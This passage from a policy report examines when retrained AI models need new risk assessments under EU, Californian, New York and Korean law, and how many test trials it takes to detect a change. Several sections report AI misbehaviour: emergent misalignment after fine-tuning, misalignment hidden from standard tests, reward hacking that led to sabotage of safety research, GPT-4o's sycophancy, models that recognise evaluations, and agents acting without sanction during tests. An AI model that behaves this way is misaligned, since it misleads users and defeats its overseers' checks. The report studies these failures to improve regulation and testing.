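The Commission can reply that compute is easy to check and that a low threshold would burden thousands of small companies that only adapt a model to their own work. The one-third figure is also only an indicator. The basic test includes a significant change in systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle treat someone who makes a dangerous modification with little compute as a new provider. But this is unlikely, because the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it equates with exceeding a third of the original compute.

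The criticism is therefore right about the modifier's duties. Someone who used 2 × 10^22 operations to train a downloaded model to help with cyberattacks would not have to do a systemic-risk assessment under the indicator. But the original provider would have had to consider that possibility before releasing the model for download.

### Why the test for high-risk systems does not carry over

The Act does define when a changed high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, must be assessed again. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance with those requirements or changes its intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown, the Digital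 Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) with input from members including Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a retailer's recruitment tool. The retailer would probably be making a substantial modification if it started using the tool to judge employees for promotion, fed it performance reviews and added video analysis. Routine retraining on the last 12 months of applications is harder to classify, because it may slightly change how the tool treats different groups. In June 2026 the AI Office was still working on guidelines for such cases.

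This test does not transfer well to general-purpose models. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that such a model has no single intended purpose for a change to depart from. They see more promise in a同 provider planning for certain changes and assessing them in advance. However, they know of no technique that can predict how a given amount of fine-tuning will alter a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. CERRE adds that general-purpose AI systems lack an initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

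Under the Code, the Model Report partly fills this gap because it records why the provider accepted the risks and under which conditions that reasoning fails. But planning a change in advance does not exempt it from reassessment, although it can for a high-risk system. A signatory that expects to add a web browser in March can test the model with one before the February release and reuse the results if they are still valid when the browser is added. This works better for tools, which a provider can connect in advance, than for further training, whose results it cannot yet test.

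The two sets of rules can also classify the same update differently. In another of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The newer version may be a further stage of an existing model for the model's provider, but the replacement may be a substantial modification for the vendor, depending on whether the original conformity assessment anticipated it.

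## How to find out what retraining has changed

A provider can judge whether a change is material only if it knows what the change did. This is fairly simple for a new tool, because the provider can list what the model can now reach. Retraining is harder to judge because a language model has no separate part for each skill. The same parameters help to produce a recipe, a piece of code and a reply to someone in distress, so training that adjusts them for one purpose can alter answers that nobody meant to change.

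A test result from before retraining describes parameters that the provider has since replaced. The result probably still holds for most behaviours, but a higher average score does not prove that it does. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined updates of open models for "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

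### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before fine-tuning. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for instance, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

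Others have since produced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, to 168 prompts on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also found it in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own highly rated answers more likely.

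A provider cannot rely on another model's good result, because the size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship with model size. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B's result may be low because the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of that model.

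Some of the follow-up evidence is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad training worked again. They did reproduce the effect, so their result casts doubt mainly on quick fixes. It is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restore good behaviour.

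A fix for misalignment can also hide it from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

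A provider would not choose bad training data on purpose, as Betley's team did, but it can reward bad behaviour by accident. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* quotes Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage AI safety research "as an unintended consequence". Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that in the same study, further safety training on chat prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

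### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that it also endorsed harmful statements. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

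The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed their combined effect.

The company had checked the combined model in four ways before release:

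| Check | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good results | No test used for release decisions tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Nothing that stopped the release | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Ratings and usage did not show whether agreeable answers were good for people |
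| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures |

The user trial is the most worrying of these failures because flattery raises users' approval, so the harm was recorded as a success. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company has since added flattery to its release tests and promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

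A harmless quirk took much longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company found that a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors with such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers given without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's output as training data. By the time the company found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. The delay would have mattered a great deal if the reward had favoured bad medical advice.

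### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two general ways to judge how much a modified model differs from the original. The more thorough one is to test both models and compare the results, either by capability or answer by answer.

A capability profile gives the model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, according to how difficult the tasks are that it can solve. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences:

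distance = |change in capability 1| + |change in capability 2| + … + |change in capability 4|

If successive updates move each capability in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the original, which helps to expose gradual change. But each distance is the sum of the changes in four domains, so a rise of two levels in one domain gives the same distance, 2, as a rise of half a level in all four. For systemic risk, the largest single change may matter more than the sum. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure that records only the largest change, but they prefer the sum for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one.

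The answer-by-answer method uses a score called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, on multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages the totals over all questions. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

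expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and −1 means perfect disagreement. If the probabilities are unavailable, the tester can assign a probability of 1 to each model's chosen answer.

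Suppose two versions of a model each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | 75 |
| Only the old version right | 5 |
| Only the new version right | 5 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 5 |

The versions agree on 85 questions. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. Accuracy is unchanged because the new version gets five questions wrong that the old one got right and corrects five others. CAPA shows that something has changed but does not distinguish the new errors from the corrections.

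An unchanged model does not always get a CAPA score of 1 when compared with itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 90% on every four-option question and divides the rest equally. If a tester compares the model with itself using these probabilities, observed and expected agreement are both 0.813, so CAPA is 0. A low score between the old and new versions can therefore be interpreted only alongside the old version's score against itself.

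Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because a general-purpose model has too many uses for any practical set of questions to cover. But either method might have missed the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's propensities (what it tends to do) more than its capabilities. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave that for future work.

The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues is closer to what is needed because it scores deception, discrimination, flattery and five other behaviours separately. They compared it with the usual method, a single misalignment rate based on eight questions. The single rate reflected the overall size of a change reasonably well, but it poorly indicated which behaviours had changed. Of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code gave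 an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although the discrimination score shifted by 0.18.

### Estimating the change from the training

The cheaper approach that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe is to predict the change from facts about the training, known as proxies. These include the method, cost, compute, amount and variety of data, and strength of the alteration, measured, for example, by the number of parameters changed. Not every proxy suits every alteration. For example, quantisation, which stores the parameters with less numerical precision to save memory, uses no new training data, so only the loss of precision is informative.

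One suggested way to find out which proxies work is to apply one method at different strengths to several models, measure how much each model's capability profile changes, and check whether the proxies predict the size of the change. For quantisation, a tester could store the same models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter. A regulator could concentrate on the few methods that developers use most. The results for one method would not carry over to another, because some methods need far fewer resources than others to change a model. It also matters whether the change adds or removes a skill, since adding one is much harder.

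Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set the threshold for either approach, so a provider that wants to use these methods to decide whether to retest has to choose its own threshold.

Experiments by Domingues and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and compute used in retraining is, on its own, a poor guide to how a model's behaviour will change. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones, using the same method and settings. The control models hardly changed. A provider that recorded only the method, the compute and the number of examples might have predicted the same change in both sets of models.

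Signals from inside the model may work better. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature associated with a toxic persona predicts whether a model will show emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Providers can use these signals because they have full access to their own models, but outside testers usually cannot.

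For everyday errors, Sheng and Lu found no signal that worked best across all tasks and updates. The model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far its output had shifted helped more often with harder mathematics and code. They also report that earlier studies disagree about Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. One study found that it strongly predicts what a model forgets in training, and another found its value limited and inconsistent. Sheng and Lu tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On present evidence, such signals can help a provider decide where to test first, but they are not sufficient grounds for skipping a test.

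### Can a provider limit the change in advance?

It would be better still to guarantee before an update that behaviour will stay within certain bounds, but Pacchiardi and colleagues doubted that this would soon be possible. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test whether they were right.

One method starts with a trained model and a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the original task. It calculates a range for each parameter so that every combination of values within the ranges meets the requirement. If later training pushes a parameter outside its range, the method moves it back to the edge. The updated model is therefore guaranteed to meet the requirement, whatever data or training method the provider used.

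So the doubt was overstated for some models, but the experiments were much simpler than retraining a frontier model. One used a network with two small image-processing layers and a final layer to recognise handwritten digits. Others updated only the last layer of an image model, or a simple classifier that sorted text using the output of an unchanged language model. Post-training of a frontier model usually changes far more than the last layer. The bounds also become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to learn.

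The method also needs a requirement that a computer can score on a representative sample, and no such sample exists for the requirement "does not make lonely people dependent". Even for a simple error rate, the guarantee must allow for the sample's limited size. With the paper's formula and 95% confidence, that allowance is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples. Guaranteeing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million examples, even if the model made no errors on them. Pacchiardi and colleagues' doubt still applies to the large models that the Code covers.

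### How many trials a comparison needs

Providers have to test, and detecting rare failures takes many trials. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The provider can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A model failing at that rate would give about 3,000 dangerous answers a day in a million daily conversations.

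If no trial produces a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is, as a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million.

Comparing two versions takes more trials, because both results are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of trials per version is:

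n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a doubling of the failure rate, the formula gives these figures:

| Failure rate of old and new version | Trials per version | Expected failures |
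|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

The provider needs to see roughly the same number of failures in each of the last three cases, so rarer failures require more trials. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can show that a common problem has become twice as common, but it is almost useless for a rare one.

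These figures assume that every trial is independent. Six wordings of the same question are not independent, because a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. If the correlation between the answers is 0.5, the test needs about 82,000 trials instead of 23,500. Testing many behaviours also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the 5% by 20 solves that problem but nearly doubles the trials needed for each behaviour, from 23,500 to about 44,700.

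Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce the number of trials needed, sometimes several-fold, according to Kaplan's review of the statistics. Kaplan also recommends a "null test", which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model and should show no difference apart from noise. In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, unchanged versions asked the same questions again gave different answers in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another. A provider that finds a 5% difference between two versions needs this baseline to interpret it.

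The standard errors reported in typical evaluations are also 40 to 60% too small, according to research that Kaplan cites. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, an unchanged model will appear to have changed in about a third of comparisons instead of one in 20.

### Why testing falls behind

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Velez and colleagues' experiment on covert persuasion took 12 weeks from the first day of normal use to the last survey. A study of that length would often finish after the version it tested had been replaced, and researchers would then have to argue that its results still applied.

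Effects that build up slowly are harder still to attribute. If a user becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months, two or three versions may have contributed. A provider can separate their effects by keeping a random group of users on the old version for longer, but the groups must be very large. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated, detecting a rise to 0.16% would take about 2.4 million users on each version. OpenAI has that many users, but no university does. Keeping people on an old version is also hard to defend if the new one fixes a dangerous fault.

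Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and larger models tend to be better at it. Kaplan describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This ability can change between versions, so a new version that scores better on safety may be safer or may only be better at spotting the test. Kaplan compared results on the questions that looked most like tests with results on the others and found no sign of a difference, but could not rule the problem out.

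A model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice with different shares of harmful examples. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, its answers showed no detectable effect until that share reached 90%. Even filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide some of the change. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a provider that tests only the default setting may approve a model that behaves worse for its customers than it did in testing.

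Each such setting multiplies the number of trials needed. A provider with four versions in use, each with reasoning on or off and with or without tools, has 16 combinations to test. At 23,500 trials per combination, testing for a single behaviour takes 376,000 trials.

Running more trials does not help when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models already solve nearly all of it. If the old version solves 99 of 100 hacking tasks, the new one can score at most one point higher, however much more dangerous it has become. The provider then needs harder tasks and has to run the old version on them too, because its score on the easier tasks cannot be compared with the new version's score on the harder ones.

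Outside testers may not know that there is a new version. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but code the model produced the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure may be the cause, but ordinary variation between answers could explain a single failure just as well. Repeating the test many times on both days would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

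### Testing in tiers

If a provider released a new version every month and spent the Code's suggested 20 business days testing each one, it would be testing for 240 days a year, nearly every working day. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call complete revalidation "often impractical" because of the computing it requires, the delay and missing data. The obvious answer is to test every version a little and some thoroughly.

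For the light tests, *RADE* (2026) recommends using a fixed set of requests to check whether old behaviour has survived, and a fresh set to check how the new version handles situations that the fixed set does not cover. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing to answering. If 20 of 1,000 requests have a different type of outcome, drift is 2%, and a person can inspect those 20. The paper acknowledges that this measure misses changes in the content of an answer. The measure would probably have missed the flattery in GPT-4o, because both versions answered the user.

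*Test Before You Deploy* recommends sorting tests by type of risk, so that a good average cannot hide failures in one category. In its small manual trial with several Claude models, code for databases and logins mostly stayed stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict data format often failed.

The scheme below is one way to combine these ideas with the sample sizes above. The costs are illustrative and assume one cent to generate and grade a short answer, EUR 100 for a long agent task and EUR 100 for each participant in a human study.

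| Tier | When | What the provider does | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Every version | 3,000 questions on each of ten behaviours, some fixed and some fresh | EUR 300; hours |
| Targeted | New training data or rewards, or a warning from the light tests | 23,500 trials on each of three behaviours, with reasoning on and off, including prompts that resemble the new training data | EUR 1,410; days |
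| Full | A material change or a fixed date | Expert and outside testing, with 1,000 long agent tasks | EUR 100,000 plus staff; about a month |
| Human study | Continuously, across several versions | 3,000 people assigned at random to old and new versions | EUR 300,000 plus staff; three months or more |

Short automated tests are cheap even in large numbers, so a provider has little excuse for omitting them. But 23,500 long agent tasks at EUR 100 each would cost EUR 2.35 million per model version to test one behaviour. If an expert spent ten minutes grading each of 23,500 answers, grading would take more than 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A provider will therefore often have to accept less certainty about a model's behaviour as an agent than in chat, although the agent may be able to do more damage.

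The weak point of any tiered scheme is the rule for moving up a tier. With 3,000 trials per version, the light tests have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. They work well for common problems, but for rare and severe ones a clean result is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The provider's expectations are no better as a trigger, since OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle". Facts about the training are a safer basis. A rule requiring targeted tests for any new reward signal would have covered that update, though the tests would still have needed to cover flattery.

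## How other laws draw the same duty

Five sets of rules now impose some version of this duty, but they differ on which harms a company must assess and when it must reassess them. For example, a retrained model that needs a new risk assessment in the EU may need none in California, and a social media company may have to assess harms that a model provider can leave out.

| Law | Who owes the duty | Harms covered | When to assess or report again | Maximum fine |
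|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Four specified risks, plus any other risk the provider finds to be systemic | Before each new model, after material changes, and every six months for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident of a listed kind | For each new or substantially modified model; yearly framework review; summaries on internal use, normally quarterly | $1 million per violation |
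| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, but the regulator must agree to any schedule other than quarterly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Risks across the system's life cycle, with no list of harms | Continuously, with no fixed interval | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
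| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, health, minors and wellbeing | Every year, and before launching functions with a critical impact on these risks | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Californian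 law.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk". In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

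- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because of the condition about human oversight, the second item would not cover the attack in the invented hospital example if the criminals directed it themselves, even if more than 50 patients died. The Code would cover it, because its definition of cyber offence includes enabling people to carry out attacks. SB 53 covers a model's help to people only when that help is with weapons of mass destruction. The law does not define "meaningful" oversight, so it is unclear how the condition applies to an attack in which a person approves a few decisions and the model does the rest.

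### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 does not cover most of the societal harms on the EU's wider list. It also does not cover manipulation, which every signatory of the Code must assess. Its list of incident types does not include discrimination, emotional dependence or wrong voting information, however many people they affect.

The law also leaves out most economic harms. An outage that stopped thousands of businesses could cost more than $1 billion, but it would not count, because a model that has stopped working is not attacking anyone or evading control. Unemployment and a lending error shared by many banks would be left out for the same reason. Losses in the value of equity are excluded too, so a fall in share prices after an AI-driven attack would not count towards the $1 billion.

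Emissions from data centres involve no single incident. Environmental damage could count only indirectly, for instance if an unsupervised agent hacked a chemical plant and the spill ruined more than $1 billion worth of property.

The single-incident rule also leaves out large totals made up of small losses. In their estimate of extra yearly cyber damage, Anterola and colleagues attributed about $50 billion to common attacks such as phishing. If the average loss were $100,000, or a ten-thousandth of the threshold, that would be about 500,000 incidents a year.

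*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the Californian and EU incident rules by Gomez and colleagues. The comparison found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each below the threshold, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. One rule in California's SB 53 comes close to covering near misses. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Theft of a model's parameters is reportable on its own only if it leads to death or injury.

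### When a Californian developer has to report again

SB 53 attaches its duties to documents. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that the law does not define "material modification" or require a list of what changed.

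A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A small developer's report contains little more than contact details, the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

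The law leaves each developer to define "substantially modified" in its own framework. For the hypothetical model released in February 2027, a report would be due at release. The web browser added in March would require another only if the developer's criteria treated a new tool as a substantial modification. The rival's near miss in May would require nothing, and the law has no equivalent of the Code's six-month update. OpenAI expected its flattering GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it would probably not have counted as a substantial modification. Even if it had, the report could have left out the flattery, because flattery is not a catastrophic risk.

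California requires more for models that a company has not released. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The rule does not require a new assessment each quarter. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

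Models can pose risks before release. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

In November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The state calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public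 nuisance is a much older legal concept than SB 53, and the Act states that its duties add to those under other laws. A harm below SB 53's thresholds can therefore still lead to a lawsuit, even though the Act would not have required the developer to assess it in advance.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The revision was signed on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaced the text with one modelled on California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and the same compute threshold, yearly framework review, 30-day rule and report for new or substantially modified models.

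New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years, and share the office's running costs. A developer may request a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, but the office must agree. New York also requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase that isn't in California's text.

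New York's new office can make rules, while California's agency has no broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York office could use this power to define a substantial modification more precisely, or to require more information after an incident. It probably could not extend the law to cover harms to elections or jobs, because the legislature set the definition of catastrophic risk.

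The Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines as "starting at" that amount. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas a 3% fine under the AI Act would be $15 million. Fines for several violations could add up, but publicity and lawsuits probably deter the largest companies more than the fines do.

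### Whether Washington will override the states

As of mid-September 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws, but both chambers were discussing proposals to do so. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the Californian and New York laws prime targets. His executive order cannot itself override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

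In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States were still adding rules at the time. The draft came shortly after a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

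The two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would create a national, risk-based framework for frontier AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in a House committee. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go well beyond transparency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

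An override would therefore not necessarily weaken the duty. If Congress passed something like the Senate draft, developers would no longer face two sets of state reporting rules, but they would answer to a regulator that could stop a release, which neither state law allows. If Congress only banned state rules, nothing would replace them. Both state laws already let federal rules replace part of their own, since their agencies can accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

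### South Korea's life-cycle duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires operators of the AI systems trained with the most compute to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, to run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The accompanying decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. The criteria also cover how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect life, physical safety and fundamental rights, so compute alone does not trigger the duty.

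The article does not list harms. An operator could read "risks" to include manipulation or discrimination, or confine it to accidents and weapons. The text supports either reading better than it supports leaving the question to each company. Because the duty lasts for the whole life cycle, it must cover retraining, but the Act sets no interval for reassessment and does not specify how large a change requires one.

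There is also little pressure to settle these points soon, because the maximum fine is 30 million won and the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

### How rare binding duties are

Few other countries have gone even this far. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own but are influential as markets or rule-makers. They covered four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. They found no binding duty outside the EU for a model developer to evaluate its model. This finding is consistent with the Korean rule because the study treats risk assessment and evaluation as separate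 areas.

Binding rules in these places also tend not to cover the developer. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and duties usually fall on the companies that use or sell AI products. Prohibitions address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so a regulator generally has to wait until someone misuses it. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on what they find.

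The 22% counts every provision equally, so a strong statute counts the same as a minor clause in a procurement rule. The study leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. It still shows that a provider outside the EU, Korea and a few American states will mostly find guidance and strategies.

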